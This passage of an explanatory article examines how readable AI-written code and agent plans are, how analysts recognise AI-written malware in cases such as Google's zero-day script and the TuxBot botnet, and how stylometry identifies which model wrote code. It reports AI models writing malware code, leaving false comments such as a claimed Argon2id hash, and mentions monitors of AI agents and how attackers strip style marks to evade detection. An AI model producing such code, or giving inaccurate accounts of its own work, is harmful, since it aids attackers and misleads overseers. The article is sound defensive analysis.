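# The Readability of AI-Written Code and Plans as an Aid to Defenders and Overseers

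## How AI models write code and plans by default

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write code with comments, descriptive names and messages about the program's progress. For longer jobs, they often write a plan as well. Security analysts look for these features as a sign that a model wrote a piece of malware, and they read the comments for clues to how the attacker worked. People who supervise AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, with tools such as a command line) read the same kind of text to follow what the agents are doing.

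An *artifact* is anything an AI system produces that outlasts the run, such as code, comments, plans, notes and reports. *Default legibility* is how readable AI-made artifacts are when nobody has asked for readability or trained specifically for it. The following program, an invented example in the typical style, copies photos to a backup folder.

```python
"""
Photo Backup Script

Copies every JPEG photo from a source folder to a backup folder.
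Photos that are already in the backup folder are never overwritten.
"""
import shutil
from pathlib import Path


def backup_photos(source_folder, backup_folder):
    """Copy new photos and return the number copied."""
    # Step 1: Create the backup folder if it does not exist
    backup_path = Path(backup_folder)
    backup_path.mkdir(exist_ok=True)

    # Step 2: Copy each photo that has no backup yet
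    copied_count = 0
    for photo in Path(source_folder).glob("*.jpg"):
        destination = backup_path / photo.name
        if destination.exists():
            print(f"Skipping {photo.name}: already backed up")
            continue
        try:
            shutil.copy2(photo, destination)
            copied_count += 1
        except Exception as error:
            print(f"Error copying {photo.name}: {error}")

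    # Step 3: Report the result
    print(f"Backup complete! {copied_count} photos copied.")
    return copied_count


backup_photos("photos", "backup")
```

A programmer in a hurry might do the same job like this:

```python
import shutil, pathlib as p
d = p.Path("backup"); d.mkdir(exist_ok=True)
for f in p.Path("photos").glob("*.jpg"):
    if not (d / f.name).exists(): shutil.copy2(f, d)
```

The long version opens with a *docstring*, text at the top of a Python file or function that describes it and has no effect on what the code does. Readers learn from the docstring what the program is for, and that it is meant never to overwrite a backup, before they look at any code. The numbered steps give the order of work, so someone who cares only about the copying can go straight to step 2. A name such as `copied_count` shows what a value is for, whereas readers have to work out the meaning of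 `d` and `f`. The status messages help anyone watching the program run, and a reader who finds a line beginning with "Skipping" in a saved log can trace it to the exact branch of code that printed it.

The error handling is less informative. `except Exception` catches almost every kind of failure, so a reader can tell that the program should continue after a failure, but not which failure the author had in mind. Someone who had once lost photos to a full disk would probably have written a narrower handler. The terse version stops at the first failure.

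### Why models write this way

Several developers have described their training data, and these accounts partly explain how models write code by default. For *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) took Python files from public repositories and had a model rewrite them. A style pass enforced ten criteria from Google's Python style guide, including descriptive names, modular functions and error handling. A further pass made each file self-contained and turned trivial snippets into instructive examples. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on a mix of text that included the rewritten code. Its first-attempt success rate on a standard set of programming problems was 17 percentage points higher than after equal training with a collection that others had filtered but not rewritten. The style pass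 alone added seven to nine points. Models learn better from textbook-like code, so developers have a reason to prefer it apart from its readability to humans. The pipeline also gave files lower scores for wordy comments, which suggests that the training encourages tidiness more than commentary.

Other developers have taken up the method, so their models also learn from an earlier model's version of good code. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA rewrote all its raw Python this way and added synthetic dialogues between a student and a teacher about pieces of code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents a model that was also trained on dialogues explaining code step by step. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes converting web pages, including ones on programming and education, into clean Markdown, a simple format with headings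 and lists. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) extends the rewriting of code to 15 languages. It reports that the new files scored about 8 out of 10 for quality however poor the originals were, though the judge was a larger model from the same family as the rewriter.

After this first stage, developers train a model on selected answers and on rewards, and some have explicitly asked for readability at this point. When Meta had its models write sample answers for further training, it instructed them to make the code readable and well documented, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The published example shows added comments and more informative variable names. An earlier version of the model then graded the samples for correctness and style, and Meta kept those that passed both checks. Meta also found it helpful to require the model to explain its thinking in comments when it generated solutions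 to practice problems. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), a dataset for training models on coding preferences, includes readability principles such as writing brief comments and documentation.

Rewards can also have side effects. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) recounts that Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, rewarded its model for coding style and communication. During training, the model began to leave long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) in code comments. Cursor lists this among the behaviors that led it to adjust the rewards.

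This evidence documents what went into the models, and it is a natural inference that it also explains the style of their code. Fujii and colleagues measured whether the code worked, not how many comments it had. The idea that models comment heavily because people like it has even less support. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 experts to choose between pairs of programs and found more disagreement about commenting than about complexity, modularity or general readability. Two experts who rated the same pair differed on average by 1.93 steps on a six-point scale. Automated judges may partly explain the heavy commenting. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that in chat, AI judges gave more weight to explanation than human users did, so a developer who trains on such judgments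 could end up with a model that explains more than users want. But the same judges gave clarity too little weight when they assessed code completions and edits, so the net effect is unknown.

Agents write plans for a more practical reason. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and an agent that works for hours goes through more text than fits. Developers therefore tell agents to write things down. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends keeping a plan file as a "living document"; a very similar file enabled Codex, the company's coding agent, to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, the first session creates a progress log, and each later session does part of the work and adds an update. Anthropic has also described clearing the context window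 and starting a new agent from a handoff document that contains the old agent's state and next steps. Harvard Agentic Science, a guide for researchers, recommends a running list even for small tasks, in case the internet connection drops.

The main reader of such a file is the agent itself in its next session, although OpenAI points out that users can check the plan before a long run starts. The agent can also damage the file. Anthropic's team stored its feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown (AI Engineer, 2026).

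The word "default" is slightly inexact here, because Meta trained for tidy code and OpenAI asks for a plan. They did so to get better programs, satisfy programmers and help agents keep track of their progress, and any help to malware analysts is a side effect.

### Readable, true and distinctive

Code can be easy to read, its text can accurately describe what the program does, and its style can be characteristic of a particular model. The backup script shows that each of these properties can hold without the other two, though people often confuse them.

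The long version is easy to read, but some of its text is already false. According to the docstring, the program copies every JPEG photo, but the code copies only files whose names end in `.jpg` and skips those ending in `.jpeg`. The program also prints a closing message that the backup is complete, even if every copy failed. If someone deleted the three lines starting at `if destination.exists()`, the program would overwrite old backups, contrary to its docstring. The style also doesn't prove that a model wrote the code, since a patient human teacher writes much the same way.

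A comment can also be accurate without explaining the code or revealing who wrote it. If the terse version included the accurate comment `# new .jpg only`, a reader who knows no Python would still learn almost nothing, and nobody could guess the author. Other comments hint at their author but are neither accurate nor helpful. Suppose someone removed the terse version's check for existing files and added the comment "Certainly! Here is the improved script." The phrase would suggest a chatbot, but it would explain nothing about the code, and it would be false because removing the check made the script worse.

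*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of comments' accuracy from that of their readability. The researchers placed a strong model's comments at the start of a weaker model's answer to a programming problem and let the weaker model continue. On problems that the strong model had solved, the weaker Qwen3-8B succeeded 53.6% of the time without the comments and 70.8% with them. The researchers then had a model falsify one point in each block of comments, such as the name of the algorithm, while keeping the length and tone. The comments looked as helpful as before, but Qwen3-8B's success rate fell to 48.2%, slightly lower than with no comments.

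Heavy commenting alone is also not a reliable sign that a model wrote the code. Pan and colleagues compared 88 models and found that comments made up 0.1% of the output of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and 71.4% of the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both solved about 81% of the problems. About one model in ten wrote almost no comments. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) shows that human programmers also comment frequently on one large set of programming problems. Human programmers may also be starting to write more like models, since *code_transformed* (2025) finds that code on the hosting site GitHub has drifted towards the traits of model-written code since early 2023.

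### The defender and the overseer

How much each property matters depends on the reader. A defender, such as an analyst at a security company, has a hostile file but no access to the model that may have written it or to the conversation behind it. Distinctive style matters to the defender because the file may contain the only evidence of its origin. False comments are a danger because the attacker could easily have edited them.

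An overseer runs the model and already knows that it wrote the code, so distinctive style is of little use. The overseer also has the model's logs and can use them to compare a comment with what the agent did. There is often too much for one person to read, so the overseer relies on a *monitor*, a person or program that reads a model's reasoning, actions or outputs to detect misbehavior. The overseer may also have the model's chain of thought, though researchers disagree about how far to trust it.

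### How readable the code is beside human code

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, has compared an agent's code with its own engineers' work. *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn et al., 2025) begins with a June 2024 survey of 118 practitioners inside and outside the company. Of these, 81% agreed that readability is important, and 65% spent more than half their time reading code. Model-written code was more readable than human code according to 39% of respondents, while 34% found the two similar and 27% found human code more readable.

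The researchers then took 144 finished Jira tasks, with 250 code files in six programming languages, and had Atlassian's agent HULA redo them. HULA ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. An engineer normally corrects HULA's plan and code, but the researchers left the engineer out to keep the comparison fair. They scored both sets of files on eight automatic measures and reported each difference as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random HULA file scores higher than a random human file, minus the chance that it scores lower.

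| Measure | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.230 |
| Share of comments | 0.124 |
| Decision paths (cyclomatic complexity) | 0.015 |
| Maintainability index | −0.225 |
| Four Halstead measures (from counts of operators and operands) | 0.201 to 0.208 |

HULA's files were slightly longer and scored slightly worse on maintainability, but they had almost the same number of decision paths. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe the difference in comments as not significant but report a p-value of 0.005 for it; the effect is negligible either way. They conclude that the two kinds of code are comparable in readability.

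That is fair for the structure of the code, but the measures hardly register the features that make the backup script easy to follow. The maintainability index is

max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100/171),

where *V* is the program's Halstead volume, *C* the number of decision paths and *L* the number of lines. Nothing in it rewards a docstring or a good name. If *L* includes comment lines, an author who doubles the length of a file with accurate comments lowers its score by about 6.6 points out of 100.

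Newer measurements are mixed. *code_transformed* finds model-written solutions generally easier to maintain than human ones. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined 403 changes to Python code that agents had described as improving readability or clarity. The maintainability index fell in 56.1% of them, though the median fall was only 0.12 points, and the code grew longer in 71.5%. Agents' prose about code can also be hard to read. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), agents' review comments on other people's code scored about 43 for reading ease, compared with 67 to 73 for human reviewers' comments, where higher is easier.

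People who build software with an AI agent may still understand the resulting code poorly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. The agent's users completed more of the task but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Several praised the agent's comments and well-named functions, but among the 27 agent users, those with shorter and less commented code understood it better. With so few students, that result is exploratory, and it cannot show whether the comments themselves hindered understanding. Reviewing the agent's changes also seems to have helped. Students who approved them file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let changes through unreviewed, although the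 students who reviewed changes also knew more about web programming to begin with.

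## Recognizing that a model wrote a piece of code

By 2024, security companies were treating heavy commenting as a sign of AI authorship. That year, Proofpoint and HP each reported malicious scripts with a tidy comment above almost every step.

An *indicator* is a feature of an artifact that makes one explanation of its origin more likely than another. Its strength is the ratio of how often it appears in model-written code to how often it appears in code that people wrote by hand. A comment on every function is common in both, so the ratio is modest. A comment that mentions "the user" who asked for the code is rare even in model-written files, but people hardly ever write one, so it can be stronger evidence than a hundred tidy comments.

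### Collecting and weighing the signs

Analysts usually collect the features that look out of place, group them by possible cause, consider other explanations for each feature, and then state how sure they are.

Comments and docstrings are the best-known signs that a model wrote a piece of code. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says that some malicious scripts have a comment describing each function, often in a fixed format and sometimes with emojis. Commenting each function is good practice in ordinary software, but malware authors rarely do it. Kaye adds that not every script with these features comes from a model.

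A second group of signs involves formatting and structure, including numbered steps, help menus, colored output, and log messages that all follow one pattern in correct English. Log messages have an advantage over comments because compiling source code into a binary file removes the comments but keeps the messages, which the program has to print.

Models also invent facts. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found malware that begins with the line `import mimikatz`. Mimikatz is a Windows program for stealing passwords, and no such Python library exists, so the script stops before it does any harm. A person could make the same mistake but would probably fix it after running the script once.

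Placeholders are example values that the user of the code should have replaced. They are good evidence that whoever ran the code did not write it, but weak evidence that a model did. As Kaye told Zorz, names such as "MyWindowClass" have long turned up in malware because malware writers copy sample code from the internet.

The strongest signs that a model wrote a piece of code are pieces of text left over from a chat, such as fragments of the model's reply or reasoning. Arctic Wolf's collection includes scripts with numbered citation markers in the middle of the code. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, inserts such markers when it searches the web, so they suggest that the script's author asked it to research a technique and pasted in the answer without removing them.

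Analysts cannot simply add these signs up, because some of them tend to occur together. Thorough docstrings, consistent formatting and a help menu all come from the same habit of writing, and a careful human whose code has one of them is likely to include the others. Finding all three may therefore be little more evidence of a model than finding one. An invented fact or leftover chat text has a different cause, so it adds more evidence.

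The confidence an analyst states should match the evidence. Rapid7 analysts who found an attacker's folder of test files had only the structure and phrasing of some README files to go on, and wrote that these "may have been generated with LLMs". In *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, Huntress analysts describe asking a chatbot for its opinion on one suspicious script. This adds little, because the chatbot has no record of who wrote the script and can use only the features that the analyst can already see.

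### Google's zero-day case

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker does. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a Python script that exploited one in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The script let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login step, such as a code from a phone. Several criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, who fixed it.

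Google's analysts had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model, and they gave these reasons:

- The script was full of educational docstrings.
- One docstring gave the flaw an invented severity score on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10.
- The code followed a textbook Python format, with detailed help menus and a neat class, `_C`, that held the codes for colored text.

The CVSS score is the most telling of these signs. Public write-ups of known flaws usually include one, but nobody had published this flaw, so there was no official score to copy. Criminals gain nothing by rating their own secret exploit, whereas a model trained on thousands of public write-ups might well fill in the field anyway. A person could have worked out a score with the public calculator, so its presence doesn't prove that a model wrote the code, but a tidy programmer is less likely to add a score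 than to write docstrings.

Google gives a single confidence level for two claims, that a model helped find the flaw and that a model helped turn it into a working exploit. The style of the script supports the second claim. The evidence for the first is the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that wrongly trusted certain requests. Automated scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and tend to miss logic errors like this one. Google argues that current models are good at spotting them because they can compare what the developer meant with what the code does. But human reviewers find logic errors too, so the evidence for the first claim is weaker than the evidence for the second, and the single confidence level doesn't reflect this.

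Google also believes that the criminals did not use its own model, Gemini, but it does not name another. In this case, the code's style suggested that a model had written it but not which one.

Press coverage made the finding sound firmer. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it "the first confirmed case of its kind", whereas Google had written that it believed AI was involved. The two also differ on why the attack did not happen. SiliconANGLE mentions mistakes in the criminals' implementation, while Google suggests that its own early discovery may have prevented the exploit's use.

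### The script from the June 2026 break-in

On June 3, 2026, an intruder used stolen credentials to log in to a company's Windows server and within minutes ran a script called `Untitled1.ps1`. The script listed the users, computers and groups in Active Directory, the system Windows networks use to manage accounts. In Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, published that July, Jevon Ang and Dray Agha explain how they reconstructed the script from the server's logs. Windows can record the text of PowerShell scripts as they run, so the analysts had the source code with its comments.

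The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Ang and Agha infer that the intruder had repeatedly pasted error messages into a chatbot until it produced a version that worked. To find the network's main server, the script tried four methods in turn, then fell back on a server name written into the code, an example the intruder had never replaced. The script printed its progress in cyan, green, red and yellow. It also produced a formatted web page summarizing what it had collected, a feature the analysts suspect the model added without being asked.

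Huntress calls the script "undeniably" AI-generated, but no single sign justifies that word. People also describe scripts they share on forums as fully working, many administrators like colored output, and the unedited example server name could have come from a human's template. But it would be odd for one person to write five ways of finding a server and a polished report, then leave the example name in place. A model whose output nobody checked would produce that combination, so the finding is probably right.

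The script was dangerous because of who ran it, not how it was written. A script in the same style from the company's own administrator would have been harmless. The intruder had logged in with stolen credentials and worked from a folder where attackers often store their tools. About half an hour after running the script, the intruder brought in `s5cmd`, a legitimate program for moving files to and from cloud storage that thieves often use to copy data out.

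### TuxBot v3

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an operator controls remotely, often to flood websites with traffic. *TuxBot v3*, a 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines a botnet built for routers, cameras and similar devices. The researchers found an archive of its complete source code, which contains much more direct evidence of AI authorship than there was in the other two cases.

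Several of TuxBot's files contain a model's reasoning word for word in the comments. In one, the model writes, "If the user insists on 'all exploits', I will add it". In another, trying to remember files from earlier in the same conversation, it writes, "I created them so I should know?" Other comments begin with "Wait" or "Actually", or announce a choice after the label "DECISION:". Cursor saw its own coding model start leaving reasoning in comments during training, so at least one way this can happen is known. Nobody has established which model helped to write TuxBot.

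About 60 files open with the same warning that the code is for education and authorized security research only. Unit 42 believes the model added this disclaimer and the developer forgot to delete it. That is plausible, since the project contains so much other leftover text. The warning alone would be weak evidence that a model wrote the code, because people who publish hacking tools have used similar wording for years.

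The archive also contains a false description of its own code. The file that handles operators' passwords is labeled three times as using Argon2id, a method designed to make guessing passwords slow. The code instead repeats a simpler function, SHA-256, many times and formats the result to look like Argon2id output. Unit 42 describes this as a hallucination. Yet according to a comment deeper in the file, the Argon2 library is missing and the code will use a substitute. That comment is nearly accurate, but an analyst who read only the headings would believe the file used Argon2id.

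Not all of TuxBot came from a model. Its list of 1,496 username and password pairs has a header naming the older collection from which the developer imported it, and other parts derive from existing botnets. This mix makes it hard to tell who caused which bug. Unit 42 estimates that about 70% of the framework works, and blames most of the failures on the use of a model. In one of these failures, the program can no longer read nine of the 58 scrambled strings in a table, because someone changed the key without scrambling those nine again. Unit 42 lists this among the model's errors in its conclusion, but writes in its technical account that the developer changed the key. Readers can't tell from the comments which is correct. For a project of this size, analysts should specify which files or functions they believe a model wrote.

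In all three cases the analysts had source code. With only a compiled file, they have to rely on much weaker signs. Kaye said in November 2026 that, as far as she knew, she had not yet taken apart any fully AI-written malware in her current job. She gave VoidLink, which the company Check Point disclosed, as an example of such malware.

### What the surveys counted

Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories from February 2025 to February 2026 for files that looked model-written or that used a model while running. Its YARA rules, which are patterns that a program searches for in files, matched 22,331 files.

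| What the rule looks for | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Emojis in Windows batch scripts | 30% |
| Model-written Python packed into a stand-alone program | 18% |
| Emojis in any executable code | 9% |
| Calls to an AI provider while the malware runs | 8% |
| Access keys for AI providers in the code | 7% |
| Leftover model phrases and disclaimers | 5% |
| Batch scripts with more comments than code | 5% |
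| Remote-access tools in .NET with signs of model authorship | 4% |
| Cloud and Linux implants with such signs | 3% |
| PowerShell in the style of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals | 1% |

Two rules about emojis account for 39% of the matches. Another 15% come from the two rules about AI providers, which detect malware that uses a model, whether or not a model wrote it. Leftover text, the strongest kind of evidence, accounts for only 5%.

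Arctic Wolf's analysts then read 92 scripts by hand. More than half had file names beginning with `deepseek_`, but the analysts had chosen the 92 partly for distinctive marks of origin, so this proportion can't be applied to the other 22,000 files. The company also links a surge in malware to DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out on January 20, 2025. Monthly counts rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March and stayed high. But the search began after the release, so there are no earlier counts to compare these with.

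When they were collected, 39% of the files set off no signature-based antivirus program. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign of evasion or of newly built malware. Some of the files may also be harmless, since a rule that looks for emojis will match harmless scripts too, and people upload many files to malware repositories only to have them checked.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* started with known files and measured how many had reached customers. The team gathered 405 files from its own analysis system, the public repository VirusTotal and published research. It included any file in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or only its branding, including a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name. It then searched the records of customers' protected computers from December 2024 to June 2025 and found 12 of the 405 files, or 3%.

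The other 97% were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files companies uploaded to test their defenses, and ordinary malware posing as AI products. Some of the demonstration ransomware directed payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money.

Even the 12 provide little evidence about model-written code. Eight were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research teams believe a model helped to write. (Unit 42 gives seven in its text but lists eight in its table, and only eight brings the total to 12.) The other four were included mainly because of their connection with AI-themed lures or AI-assisted delivery. FunkSec arrives as a compiled file, and Unit 42 points to its fast development, with seven builds in six days, as a sign that a model was involved. That is suggestive at best, since a person changing a few lines at a time can build a program seven times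 in an afternoon.

Selection distorts both surveys. Arctic Wolf could find only authors who had left the marks in, so it would have missed any author who deleted the comments, removed the emojis and compiled the code. Careless authors are also likely to be less skilled. Arctic Wolf reports that it could link just 1.4% of the files to known groups and that most came from unknown or lower-skill authors, but this may be partly because skilled groups remove the marks. The number of model-written files that the rules missed is unknown, as is the number of human-written files that they caught by mistake.

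Unit 42's list has the same problem, because someone had to notice and report most of the files before the team could collect them. The team also searched only for exact copies, using a digital fingerprint that changes if a single character of the file changes. No earlier list could contain the fingerprint of a script that a chatbot wrote for one break-in, like the one Huntress recovered. The figure of twelve therefore measures only how often known AI-related files reached customers. The search ended more than a year before the report came out, and Unit 42's TuxBot work mentions six new samples that the company detected in April 2026.

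### Why "a model wrote this" is no longer evidence of malice

A style rule flags scripts that look model-written, but a defender scanning a company's scripts wants to find the malicious ones. How much the rule helps depends on how many harmless scripts also look model-written.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 scripts, of which 100 are malicious, and a style rule flags 60 of those 100. The table shows what happens as the rule flags more of the 9,900 benign scripts.

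| Benign scripts that set off the rule | False alerts | All alerts | Share of alerts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 258 | 23% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 5,010 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 7,920 | 7,980 | 0.75% |

A script picked at random has a 1% chance of being malicious. In the first row, an alert raises this to 23%, which makes the rule useful. An analyst who checks the 258 flagged scripts will find 60 malicious ones. In the second row, an alert from the same rule raises the chance to just 1.2%, and the analyst has to check 5,010 scripts to find the same 60.

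Dividing the share of malicious scripts that trigger the rule by the share of benign scripts that do gives the same result. The rule fires on 60% of malicious scripts, so this ratio is 60/2 = 30 in the first row and 60/50 = 1.2 in the second. If the rule also fired on 60% of benign scripts, the ratio would be 1 and an alert would provide no information. In the third row the ratio is below 1, so a model-like style makes a script slightly less suspicious than average. That would no longer be true if attackers adopted models as fast as everyone else.

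Ordinary programmers have been moving quickly toward having models write their code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it counts only lines the company could trace to Claude, and the tracing misses some. Amplifying (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's filing for its share sale, that the figure had passed 90% by September.

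Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had earlier estimated that AIs had written about 50% of merged code at Anthropic, but probably closer to 90% if other useful code, such as single-use scripts, is included. The second figure matters more to a defender, who has to tell an intruder's script apart from these small single-use scripts.

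*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traceable AI use in 17% of proposed code changes in open-source AI projects by the second quarter of 2026. This is a minimum, since many people use a model without leaving a trace. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) searched GitHub for explicit marks of 29 AI coding tools and confirmed AI-written changes in 6,699 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

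*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) provides the closest match to the first column of the example's table. The study trained a classifier to tell model-written Python functions from human-written ones and ran it on code from GitHub. The classifier attributed 28% of the most experienced developers' code and 41% of newcomers' code to AI. Because it relies on features of the code, these figures roughly measure how often ordinary code *looks* model-written. They also predate most of the growth in coding agents. None of these studies measured a particular company's scripts, and some model-written code would not set off a style rule. But 2% no longer looks like a realistic false-alert rate for a rule based on comments and tidy formatting, and 50% may be close to the true rate in some workplaces.

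Rarer indicators distinguish malicious scripts from benign ones more reliably. Benign scripts seldom contain citation markers or a model's remarks about "the user", even when a model wrote them, because programmers tend to delete such text before sharing the code. A rule based only on this leftover text would catch fewer malicious scripts, but a larger share of its alerts would deserve attention.

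### Style or behavior

Unit 42 concludes from its survey that defenders need nothing new, because the AI component "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". Ransomware has to encrypt files and a password stealer has to copy passwords no matter who wrote the code, and Unit 42's existing products blocked all 405 samples that would otherwise have reached a customer. Unit 42 has also argued more generally that techniques for breaking into a computer depend on how that computer works, not on the attacker's tools. Huntress agrees. A chatbot can write a new script for each victim, but any script that lists the accounts on a Windows network has to send much the same requests.

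This is a good argument, although all these companies sell products that detect behavior. Style is also far easier to change than behavior. An attacker can strip the comments from a script in seconds but would struggle to list a network's accounts without querying the network.

The evidence that behavior is enough to detect malware is less solid. Unit 42's claim that its products caught everything applies only to files the team already knew about. The products also relied on more than behavior to catch the most widespread file in the survey, a fake recipe program that reached more than 50 organizations. Its valid digital signature at first made it look legitimate. It then drew suspicion because few programs at those organizations had the same signer, and because its contents were so close to random that they must have been compressed or encrypted. Unit 42 classifies both clues as behavioral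 analysis, but they are facts about the file, available before it runs. Neither proves malice, but together they justified a closer look. A match to a model's coding style could also justify one on a machine where nobody normally writes scripts.

Arctic Wolf takes the middle position. Its first of three detection layers looks for leftover citation markers and model-linked file names, along with known malicious addresses. The other two layers use behavior and machine learning, because Arctic Wolf does not expect the first layer to catch everything.

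Style is more useful once a defender already knows that a file is malicious. CANFAIL, a program that Google links to Russian attacks on Ukrainian organizations, contains large amounts of code that does nothing, apparently to distract analysts. The model that wrote this code left comments explaining which blocks the program never uses. An analyst can check these comments and then go straight to the parts that run, though attackers could plant false comments. Google Threat Intelligence Group also inferred from the comments that the attackers had deliberately asked for the filler. In a related program, LONGSTREAM, the filler included 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

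Finding that a model wrote the file also changes how the defender searches for others like it. If the attacker can generate a fresh script for each machine, looking for exact copies is pointless, and the defender should search for features likely to stay the same. The June script saved its results in files such as `AD_Users.csv` and `AD_Report.html`, whose names are easy to search for on other computers and show what the intruder collected. The defender can also use unedited placeholders and functions that cannot work to infer which parts of the attack probably failed.

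The same style makes it harder to tell attackers apart. Arctic Wolf warns that a state-backed group and a beginner using the same model will produce code with the same traits, hiding the personal quirks that analysts used to rely on.

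## Identifying which model wrote the code, even after it has been altered

A model gives all its users' code some common traits, which hide attackers' own habits but could help an analyst identify the model. *Model attribution* means working out which AI model wrote an artifact, while *actor attribution* means working out which person or group is behind an artifact or attack. The usual method for model attribution is *stylometry*, which identifies an author from measurable habits of style. A stylometric program can weigh thousands of small features, most of which nobody would notice, rather than the handful of odd ones an analyst can weigh by eye.

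### How stylometry works

Researchers collect programs from known models, describe each program in numbers, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, did this for C programs. They wrote 300 task templates with blanks, such as the length of a list to be sorted, and filled them in to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models attempted every task, which gave 32,000 programs at a cost of about $350. The researchers removed exact duplicates and anything that would not compile, but kept near-duplicates because small differences in naming and layout are part of the style they wanted to measure. They trained on 80% of the programs and tested on the other 20%.

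To describe a program in numbers, researchers can choose the features themselves. Common choices are:

- how often short sequences of characters appear, which reflects spacing and punctuation habits
- the shape of the *syntax tree*, a diagram of which parts of the code sit inside which others (for example, how often an `if` sits directly inside a loop)
- complexity measures, such as the number of decision points plus one, which gives 4 for the photo backup function with its loop, its `if` and its error handler
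- comment habits, including how many comments there are and whether they have their own lines

Researchers can also let training find the useful features by fine-tuning a language model that has already learned from large amounts of code. Bisztray and colleagues started from CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters. They kept the half that reads text and replaced the half that writes it with a small final stage that gives each candidate author a probability.

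This classifier distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models released about a year apart, with 97.56% accuracy on the test programs. With five candidates from different developers (GPT-4.1 and one model each from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families), its accuracy was 95.40%, compared with 20% for guessing. The best classifier with hand-picked features reached 92.2% and 90.8% on the same two tests, but it trained in less than a minute for the five-way test, while the fine-tuned model took about three hours.

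The test may have been too easy. Each template produced about 13 tasks, so a test program could closely resemble programs in the training data. The researchers also tried some entirely new prompts, and the classifier identified the right OpenAI model with 99% and 100% confidence, but they do not report its accuracy over a stated number of programs.

A larger study of JavaScript answers this objection better. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write ten solutions each to 250 server programming tasks, for a total of 50,000 programs. A similar classifier picked the right model 95.8% of the time among five OpenAI models, 93.6% among ten models and 86.0% among all twenty, where guessing would score 5%. (The abstract gives 94.6% and 88.5% for ten and twenty models, perhaps from a slower training run at higher numerical precision.)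 Among the OpenAI models, most errors were between closely related models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The accuracy of a five-way classifier fell by only one or two percentage points on 500 programs collected later for completely new tasks.

### Which habits give a model away

Comments were the strongest single clue in the C programs. When Bisztray and colleagues deleted them, the accuracy of BERT, an older language model they had also fine-tuned, fell from 92.65% to 85.45% in the five-way test and by about three points in the two-way test. In their simplest example, a program that prints one sentence, GPT-4o explained both lines in comments, while GPT-4.1 wrote the same two lines without comments.

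None of the structural measures, such as counts from the syntax tree, changed the accuracy of the hand-picked classifiers by more than about 0.4 points. Structure may still be informative, because a feature adds little when others already supply the same information. BERT also scored 85.45% without comments, more than four times the score from guessing.

In *Code Fingerprints* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues identified some of the other habits. They gave 2,869 programming problems to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, a Chinese model family, and asked for solutions in C, Go, Java and Python. Claude chose the longest names. DeepSeek and Qwen more often joined the words of a Java name with underscores, although the Java convention is to use capital letters instead. ChatGPT wrote the fewest comments but was more likely than the others to put them at the ends of lines.

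A classifier can confuse these habits with the demands of the task, since any program that sorts a list will resemble other sorting programs. Guo and colleagues tried to subtract the task. Their classifier first turns a program into a list of 768 numbers, *h*<sub>base</sub>. A second network estimates *h*<sub>com</sub>, the part that solutions to the same problem have in common, and the classifier uses only the remainder:

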